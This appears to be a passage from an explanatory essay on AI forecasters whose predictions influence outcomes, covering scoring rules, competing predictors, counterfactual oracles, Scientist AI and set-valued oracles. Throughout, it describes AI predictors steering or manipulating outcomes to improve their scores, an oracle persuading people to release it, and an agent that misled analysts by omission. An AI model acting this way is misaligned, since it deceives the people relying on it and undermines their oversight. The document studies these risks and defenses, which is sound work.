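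Boeken and colleagues propose grading only the error and leaving out the uncertainty. If an agency gives the same forecast p to n similar companies and a share s of them default, its penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in s. The average penalty is then 0.04 for announcing zero and 0 for announcing 40 per cent, so the honest forecast gets the lower penalty. But the method needs at least two comparable cases, which rules out one-off events such as a particular war. It also gives every honest forecast the same grade, so it gives a forecaster no reason to avoid a harmful one.

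### Asking what would happen under each action

A decision maker can avoid some of this by asking for a separate forecast for each possible action. But this creates a new problem, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains with the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it.

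If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70 per cent. The patient then gets no extra care, so the risk is 90 per cent and the expected loss is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13. Any higher number would trigger the extra care and raise the expected loss to at least 0.41.

Suppose the unit asks for two numbers instead, one for each treatment. An honest predictor gives 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. The unit provides the care, and the expected loss is 0.16. A predictor that reports 90 and 95 per cent makes the care look harmful, so the unit withholds it. The first forecast is correct, with an expected loss of only 0.09, and nobody checks the second. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always picks the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this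 with a single predictor.

The unit could reward the predictor according to how many patients survive, an approach that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer analysed in 2020. The unit would then have to put a value on every outcome, and the predictor's reward would depend on which one occurred.

### Making two predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to grade each predictor against a rival. With two predictors,

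A's score = B's loss − A's loss,

where both losses come from their forecasts for the action the unit actually took. B's score is the same number with the opposite sign. Steering the unit towards an easily predicted action lowers both losses by the same amount, so neither predictor gains from it.

In the main version, when the predictors disagree about an action, the unit uses the more favourable forecast. It then chooses the action with the best forecast. Suppose both predictors falsely forecast that 95 per cent of patients will die with the extra care, so each scores zero. If A switches to the honest forecast of 20 per cent, the unit provides the care. A's expected loss is then 0.16 and B's is about 0.72. A gains the difference, 0.56, so the shared false forecast isn't stable. A predictor that makes a bad action look good loses to an honest rival in the same way.

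Hudson proves that whenever neither predictor could do better by changing only its own answers (an equilibrium), the unit takes its preferred action and gets honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for rejected actions may still be somewhat wrong. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition works, so developers are unlikely to create the same incentive by accident.

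The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. It also assumes that the unit will follow its rule even when it suspects the more favourable forecast is wrong, though for two predictors Hudson offers an alternative that averages their answers. The list of actions also has to cover every way the forecast can matter. If a diner asks only about restaurants, the answer may still influence which dish they order. A bank run is harder to handle, because a regulator can ask for a forecast under each of its own actions but can't choose how depositors respond to it.

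Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision maker. Models trained without competition became very accurate about the action the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker stopped gaining from their advice. With competition, both kinds of accuracy kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from one model reduced steering more, and faster, than taking away the reward for it.

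The experiment is good evidence that competition can remove an incentive to steer, but it is no evidence that ordinary models have one, because Hudson wrote the training code to follow each prediction's effect on the decision, which standard training code doesn't do.

### Which training set-ups reward steering

A training procedure improves a model by comparing forecasts, and the result depends on which outcomes it grades them against. If it grades the rating agency's forecasts of 40 per cent and zero against the same company's outcome, the uncertainty is identical for both, so only their error affects the comparison. If it shows the two forecasts to different lenders and grades each on the defaults that follow, zero scores better, at 0.20 against 0.24.

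Training a predictor on past events is safe because the predictor can't increase its reward by influencing outcomes that are already settled. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a language model with 14 billion parameters whose reward on each question was the negative of its Brier score. It was trained on more than 110,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also used past events, with about 50,000 examples. It added a reward for correct answers because the Brier score alone gave the model little reward for guessing at hard questions.

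When a predictor learns from live events, the way it updates affects which forecast it settles on. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyse a predictor that moves its forecast a little towards each outcome it observes. Like repeated retraining, this update ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome, so the rating agency's forecast would drift to the honest 40 per cent.

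Reinforcement learning can work differently. In its basic form, the trainer tries varied forecasts, scores each against the outcome that follows, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This reduces the total loss, 0.2 + 0.1p, by driving p to zero. Treutlein and Hudson warn that methods that learn to estimate the score of each possible forecast would also drive p to zero.

Developers have begun using reinforcement learning to train models on live events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that each evening selects 500 questions that will be resolved the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F. A small language model searches the web and makes four attempts at each question. A day later, the system grades the attempts by Brier score and reinforces those that scored better than the others on the same question. Three models became more accurate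 over eight days of training.

All four attempts at a question are scored against the same outcome, so this setup is safer than its resemblance to the dangerous combination suggests. Even if the system had published one of the attempts and changed the event, the change in uncertainty would have affected all four scores equally, much as in Hudson's competition. A forecast also has no effect on the temperature in Dallas. The danger would return if a company sent different forecasts to different customers and reinforced whichever ones came true most often.

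*AlphaBet* (October 2026) rewards an agent for the sum of its scores over a series of forecast dates. An agent with a public audience could then improve its Friday score through the effect of its Monday forecast, unless the trainer compared it with others forecasting the same event. The paper proves that maximising the total is equivalent to closing the gaps in the agent's knowledge and in how faithfully it reports what it knows, provided the agent can't influence the best attainable total. This condition holds for past events and the weather, but not for a bank run.

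### Choosing among models by live accuracy

A developer can also bring the reward back without changing the training rule. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test for this. A program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round, so the program can accept a worse score now to get a better one later.

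Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to manipulate the next round. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a method called population-based training. With this method, the programs often did learn to manipulate the next round, especially in large populations. Each program still learned only from its current error, but programs that happened to guess high had easier rounds and so were copied more often.

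In a simulated news service, the same method made recommendations more accurate and changed readers' interests faster. Krueger and colleagues tried moving programs between copies of the environment so that one program's manipulation would benefit a different one. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. They designed the simulation so that programs could influence readers, so it shows what selection can do when such influence is possible, but not how often it is possible in real services.

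Companies do something similar when they release two versions of a model to different customers and keep the one with the better record. How strongly this rewards steering depends on the model's influence. For the rating agency, the dishonest version scores 0.04 better, and a company would need about 830 borrowers per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If a one-point change in the forecast moved the default rate by only a twentieth of a point, and the honest forecast were again 40 per cent, the best-scoring forecast would be 39.4 per cent and its advantage about 0.00003. Detecting that would take roughly 200 million borrowers per version. The reward for steering is therefore negligible for most forecasters, but it could be large for one that a whole market follows.

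### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics argue that developers can remove the problem through careful credit assignment, which means controlling which results a training procedure attributes to which forecasts. Developers normally collect data first and then look for the model that best predicts those data, without asking how the world would have responded to a different model. A false forecast that would make later events easier to predict still counts as a mistake when it is made, so training discourages it. For more safety, developers could train only on forecasts that nobody read before the event, which is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle.

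This reply is mostly right about the training step, and the published systems for training AI forecasters are consistent with it. It doesn't cover a company that later picks the version with the best live record or the highest revenue. At most, it implies that training leads to honest forecasts, and an honest forecast can be harmful, like the hospital's 15 per cent survival estimate for patients it had stopped treating.

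A harder objection is that data on past events contain no case in which the model's own answer affected the outcome, as Hudson and Treutlein point out in an Alignment Forum post. A model that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can make identical predictions on old questions and so get the same training score. Hudson and Treutlein think a predictor that ignores all its effects would be ideal for safety, but they consider it unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. However, training on old questions doesn't reward a model for working out how to exploit an audience, so the objection applies only if the model learns to do this in some other way, for instance from training on tasks where it takes actions.

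A developer could test how a model handles its own influence by giving it questions in which the forecast's effect on the outcome is known. Suppose the developer specifies that 30 per cent of companies like the one in question default if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast p makes the rate 0.2 + 0.5p. A model that ignores its influence would forecast 30 per cent, an honest model that accounts for its influence would forecast 40 per cent, and a model that optimises its expected Brier score would forecast zero.

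## Designs meant to keep an AI predictor neutral

Designers of neutral predictors disagree about which forecast to ask for in a case like the last test. A counterfactual oracle would give 30 per cent, the default rate when nobody publishes a forecast. Scientist AI, which a Montreal nonprofit is developing, would give 40 per cent, the rate that results when lenders react to a forecast of 40. A third design, from 2026, would report the range from 30 to 40 per cent.

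### Grading only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle comes from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017), a version of the paper that warned about manipulative oracles. Each time someone asks a question, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually the machine gets a reward of zero and switches off, and then people read the answer. Occasionally nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the event and grades it with a proper scoring rule:

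reward = I × S(outcome, answer),

where I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if people read it. The oracle gets the highest expected reward by giving its best estimate of what will happen if nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed the worst about the machine. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, is trying to escape, and knows at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. That answer would earn it nothing, because the reward is always zero when there are readers to persuade.

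*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses arrows from causes to effects to show how a counterfactual oracle differs from an ordinary predictor. For an ordinary predictor of share prices, one arrow runs from the answer to the market and another from the market to the grade. A trusted forecast that a share will soon be worthless could bankrupt the company and so earn full marks. A counterfactual oracle's answer still affects the market, but its grade depends on a separate copy of the world in which nobody saw the answer.

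Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, a company earns a fixed profit x, which ranges from 0 to 25. If investors and customers read a forecast p, it earns

0.7x + 0.6p.

For a company with x = 6, the oracle learns to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. In general, the oracle forecasts x and the company earns 1.3x, so a fully trained oracle's published forecasts should be too low by 0.3x, which is typically an error of about 4.4. For a published forecast p to come true, it must satisfy p = 0.7x + 0.6p, which gives p = 1.75x, or 10.5 for this company. In training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones didn't.

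Publication raises every company's profit by the same proportion, so an investor who only wants to know which company will earn the most is not misled. But an investor who buys only if a company will earn at least 7 would wrongly turn down the one that earns 7.8.

The strongest objection to the design is that it answers a question about a hypothetical situation instead of the actual one. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone reading the answer already knows its premise is false.

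That objection is much weaker when the prediction is a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that their own response will make wrong. A government that asks how many people an epidemic will kill wants a figure like Imperial College's 510,000 so that it can prevent those deaths.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from the answers nobody reads. If its operators hide one answer in 100, they need 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 grades, and each hidden answer leaves somebody to decide without a forecast. Questions must also concern something measurable, so that an automatic system can grade the answers. A doctor who asks whether a treatment will work learns something useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

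People must also not respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle. If they do, the first oracle has to predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer, rather than a world without advice. In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke could treat this as a rule for a laboratory to follow, but it is much harder to enforce when any depositor can get a forecast about a bank from several AI systems within seconds.

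Holtman's version doesn't hide real answers, so users don't have to go without forecasts. The system models a world in which its users see a blank screen, and gives the answer that best predicts events in that world. However, it has no record of what people do when they see a blank screen. Holtman suggests it could learn from occasions when users received an answer to an unrelated question.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed a "low-bandwidth" oracle. People do read its answers, but it can only choose from a short list of safe ones. An oracle limited to "yes" and "no" can't persuade people to let it out of a laboratory, but its answer to whether a bank will fail could still determine whether the bank does. Armstrong and O'Rorke advise against asking it any question where naming an outcome could make that outcome likely.

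Training gives a counterfactual oracle no stake in the outcome. The oracle also never has to choose between forecasts that would each come true if published, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Publishing that forecast can still do good or harm. Suppose the bank for which published forecasts of 6, 50 and 94 per cent would each be correct has a 30 per cent chance of failing without any forecast. Publishing 30 per cent would lower the chance to 24 per cent. If the chance without a forecast were 60 per cent, publishing that figure would raise it to 63 per cent.

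### Scientist AI

A forecaster can take readers into account by asking what would happen if it announced q. Asking this for many values of q traces out the whole reaction function. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on such questions, but say that getting accurate answers to them is an open problem. They work at LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in full.

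The developers start by rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. They enter measurements, mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though he was wrong. The predictor has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. This is supposed to stop it from imitating people. It would learn to explain why somebody wrote a piece of flattery, rather than to continue the flattery as an ordinary language model does.

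The predictor then learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data. The training must be *consequence-invariant*, which means it must never reward a version of the predictor for the effects of its forecasts. This rules out reinforcement learning on live events and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release. The latter is similar to the selection that brought manipulation back in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that his team will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

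Developers may later train a new version on data that include what happened after a forecast was released. Unless the data also record how people acted on the forecast, the new version could repeat the mistake of the hospital's retrained model, even though it gets no reward for doing so.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence-invariance in a predictor with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever the predictor announces, provided that is between 25 and 75 per cent, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the counter to +5, while still forecasting correctly, by announcing 75 per cent whenever the counter was below 5 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it must give mirror-image forecasts in mirror-image situations.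 If it announces 75 per cent at +3, it must announce 25 per cent at −3, where steering to +5 would require 75 per cent.

But a predictor that pushed the counter towards zero from both sides would meet the condition. In general, the condition prevents favouritism only between futures that are interchangeable before the forecast, given everything known about the past. A bank's failure and its survival are probably too different to count as interchangeable, so the bank's protection has to come from the ban on rewarding effects.

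### How the scaffold chooses an answer

Ordinary computer code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what to release. It treats each possible answer as an action and asks the predictor what would follow. An answer q is consistent if

q = Q(event | the system announces q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. This is the fixed-point condition f(p) = p from the theory of performative prediction, with the predictor's estimate in place of the real reaction. The scaffold may choose among several such answers only by explicit, audited criteria.

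The choice of criterion affects how many banks fail. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing the answer that "commits the least about the future". For the bank, that would presumably be 50 per cent, the forecast closest to even odds. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested preferring the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm, which would be 6 per cent. Both rules are explicit, an auditor could check either, and the forecasts would be correct in both cases, but 44 more banks in every hundred would fail under the earlier rule.

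If no consistent answer exists, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest to being consistent. The pupil described earlier has a 60 per cent chance of graduating if her forecast is below 50 per cent, because she then gets help, and a 40 per cent chance otherwise. A forecast of 49.9 per cent misses by 10.1 points, and a forecast of 50 misses by 10. A scaffold that only minimised the error would announce 50, and she would get no help. If it also counted her failure to graduate as a harm, it would announce 49.9.

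The scaffold also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability h of a specified harmful event H with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(h / (1 − h)), by at least a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to one of the listed harms, so the guardrail withholds the figure.

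This design gives the predictor no stake in the outcome and moves the choice between self-fulfilling answers out of the trained network and into code that people can read. Someone still makes that choice, and it favors some outcomes over others.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training never rewards harm, it might produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers. They prove that at every step of training

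probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms depend on sorting all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when training starts from random settings. C_bad caps the factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof multiplies the two limits and averages over the bands, so the result is reassuring only if both numbers are small.

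They expect C_bad to be small because training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them could come only from accidental correlations. They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor misjudged 100 conversational turns for each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

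Bengio and colleagues give this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the figure is so small because it treats them as independent, and real predictors often make the same mistake many times for one reason. Wisconsin's dropout system, for example, put many White pupils' chances of graduating far too low because of one miscalibrated model. If one predictor in 100 underestimated the danger of a certain style of conversation, that predictor could make all 10,000 mistakes, and R_shell would be about 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

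Nobody can calculate either number in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Testers could show that R_shell is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R_shell is small.

The argument covers only the risk that the predictor is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and errors caused by too little data or computing power. They assume that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions, and that the data contain enough information to recognise the hazard. They don't establish safety when queries are malicious, when agents are built on top of the predictor, or when several predictors interact. Their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of infinite data and computation. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also describes the argument as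 a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

### Critics of Scientist AI

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that the design need not cost more, that developers could build it in stages, and that it might even be more capable.

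The paper partly supports the critics. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the training data must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for doing it. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, except in experiments, so LawZero would have to train a competitive system from scratch. LawZero was still testing the components at increasing scale in March 2026.

Wiblin writes that, until recently, the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that it only predicts, while people want agents that get things done. Bengio now believes that developers can turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. He may be right, but the published proof explicitly excludes such agents, and LawZero describes them as current research. *AI Safety* (2026) more modestly treats the predictor as one component of a system that also needs independent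 verification and operational controls.

It would also be difficult for the predictor to learn how readers react to its forecasts, because observing the world without acting on it often isn't enough to tell causes from correlations. Bengio and colleagues answer that the data can include past experiments, and that developers can set up small cases in which a forecast affects the outcome and record the results. That would teach the predictor that forecasts have effects. It is much less clear that small cases would teach it what depositors do when they read that their bank has an 80 per cent chance of failing.

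The predictor might also withhold what it knows. The summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* acknowledges this but says the system won't lie. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned.) Not lying protects users less than it seems to. The agent in the Greenfields trial had instructions never to falsify data, but it steered analysts largely by leaving out the case for the other option.

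### Reporting a range

Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks a neutral oracle should influence its readers, since people consult one to learn something and act on it. He worries that when several answers would be self-fulfilling, a capable system could learn to choose among them to get the outcomes it prefers. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule.

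In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much funding she gets. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would each be accurate once announced. The forecasts of 10 and 90 are stable, and 80 is a tipping point between them. If the oracle gives no answer, her chance of success is 40 per cent.

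A reader who receives a set C may narrow it down and act on any part of it. Heitzig therefore requires

C = { f(C′) : C′ is part of C },

where f(C′) is the probability of success if the oracle announces C′. No way of narrowing the answer can then make it wrong, and the answer contains no value that some reading of it wouldn't bring about. More than one set can meet this condition, but there is always a smallest one, by a result known as the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The oracle reports that one.

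A computer can build the smallest set from the bottom up. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the answer must include the chance if the oracle stays silent, which is 40 per cent. Announcing 40 per cent would lower the chance to 31, so 31 is added. Announcing 31 would lower it to 23, and announcing both 31 and 40 would lead to 27, so 23 and 27 are added too. In Heitzig's calculation, the process ends with every value from 10 to 26 per cent and some separate values up to 40.

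That is an awkward answer to give a founder, so Heitzig also considers requiring the oracle to answer with an interval. Suppose that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that the reaction to an interval always falls within the range of reactions to its individual values. The smallest interval then runs from the outcome without an answer to the stable forecast reached by starting there and repeatedly announcing the resulting chance. Here the announcements go 40, 31, 23, 17, 14, 12 and on towards 10, so the oracle reports 10 to 40 per cent. If everyone acts as though the answer were 25 per cent, the middle of the interval, the chance becomes about 18 per cent, which is still inside it.

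The answer leaves out 80 and 90 per cent, although either forecast would have come true. The chance without an answer, 40 per cent, is below the tipping point, so the process starts in the basin of attraction of 10 per cent and never leaves it. If the chance without an answer were 78 per cent, the oracle would report 10 to 78. If it were 82, the oracle would report 82 to 90. A four-point difference in that estimate would decide whether the founder reads a bleak forecast or a very good one.

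Heitzig offers an even-handed version whose forecast must include both the outcome if the predictor says nothing and every single-number forecast that would come true if given. For the start-up, that gives a range of 10 to 90 per cent. This range doesn't favour any possible future, but it gives the founder little information. In his model, her chance of success ends up at about 41 per cent, almost the same as if she hadn't asked.

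The designs give quite different answers to the same questions. In this table, the company would earn 6 and the bank would have a 30 per cent chance of failing if nobody read a forecast:

| | Company's profit | Bank's chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 30% |
| Scientist AI, preferring less harm | 10.5 | 6% |
| Smallest interval | 6 to 10.5 | 6% to 30% |
| Even-handed interval | 6 to 10.5 | 6% to 94% |

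Heitzig distinguishes several meanings of "unbiased". Both of his rules leave the system no choice and treat high and low probabilities alike. But the smallest set can leave out some of the forecasts that would come true, so it isn't even-handed. Someone has to choose between the two versions before the oracle answers, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision.

His method needs a predictor that can estimate how people would react to each possible announcement. If forecasts come in whole percentages, there are 101 possible forecasts and about 2.5 × 10^30 possible sets of forecasts. The interval version needs only the reactions to single numbers, but its assumption about ranges may be false. The assumption fails in his own start-up example, where a range of forecasts unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success back towards 40 per cent. He lists as an open question how to learn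 reactions to announcements that nobody has made, since outcomes are observed only for the announcement actually made.

Heitzig sees his proposal as an addition to Scientist AI. The predictor would estimate the reactions, and his rule would replace the scaffold's judgement about which consistent answer to release. The predictor can stay disinterested only if its training does not depend on which answer the rule selects. Ranges could also help the guardrail, which could use the highest plausible estimate of harm to determine whether to release an answer, withhold it or refer it to a person.

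### Who writes the questions, criteria and thresholds

The right forecast for the Greenfields board depended on how somebody defined productivity. A counterfactual oracle, a Scientist AI predictor and a set-valued oracle would each answer whichever question the board asked, but none of them would make the choice of question, options, measure or default fairer. Fornasiere and colleagues write that human science rightly reflects the questions and interests that matter in human life, but that a machine should be more detached because nobody yet knows whether AI can handle that responsibility.

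For Scientist AI, the designer also defines the harmful event and sets the thresholds. Bengio and colleagues describe both as value judgements that people have to make. They add that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole AI alignment problem. Their own definition can be imperfect, they say, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it.

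Even choosing the unit of measurement involves a judgement, of the kind RAND's economists called a criterion problem. Suppose the designer sets α at 0.69, so that the guardrail withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm. It would withhold an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, because that triples the odds, although it adds only 2 cases of harm per thousand. It would release an answer that raises the chance from 30 to 40 per cent, which adds 100 cases per thousand, because the odds increase by only 56 per cent.

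Bengio and colleagues point out that the guardrail also depends on silence being the cautious option, which it may not be. If the system usually answers questions about banks but refuses to answer one about yours, you might well withdraw your money.

An auditor can check that the scaffold follows its written criteria, but not whether the criteria are right. Few people would object to a rule that prefers the forecast under which a bank survives. But in an election, forecasts of 45 and 55 per cent for a candidate might each come true if announced, with a tipping point at 50. To choose the less harmful forecast, somebody would have to decide which candidate would do more harm. Heitzig's smallest interval has the same problem. If the candidate would get 52 per cent without a forecast, the interval is 52 to 55, which implies that the candidate will win. A range of 45 to 55 is vaguer, which is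 an advantage here because it favours neither candidate and leaves the result to the voters.

The rules about training don't limit the owner's financial dealings. A company that owned any of these systems could bet on events and then choose to publish only the answers that helped its bets.

### Users who defer

The designs govern how a system produces an answer, and none of them makes readers more likely to question it. Scientist AI comes closest, because its predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of releasing an answer, including a reader's copying the figure without thinking. A designer could list "the user stops considering alternatives" as a harmful event. Scientist AI's guardrail would then have to withhold many of the answers that people find most useful, because people often stop looking once they have a good answer.

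A range at least shows readers that the answer depends partly on what they do. But Heitzig made up the start-up's reactions for his example. It would take experiments to find out whether investors who read "10 to 40 per cent" treat it as a range or remember only the midpoint, 25.

A reliable system could make the problem worse, since people check reliable machines less. The summary of Bengio's talk says that when such a system expresses high confidence, "we can trust it". If that proves true, a board will have good reason to accept the system's forecasts and may not ask how their terms were defined.
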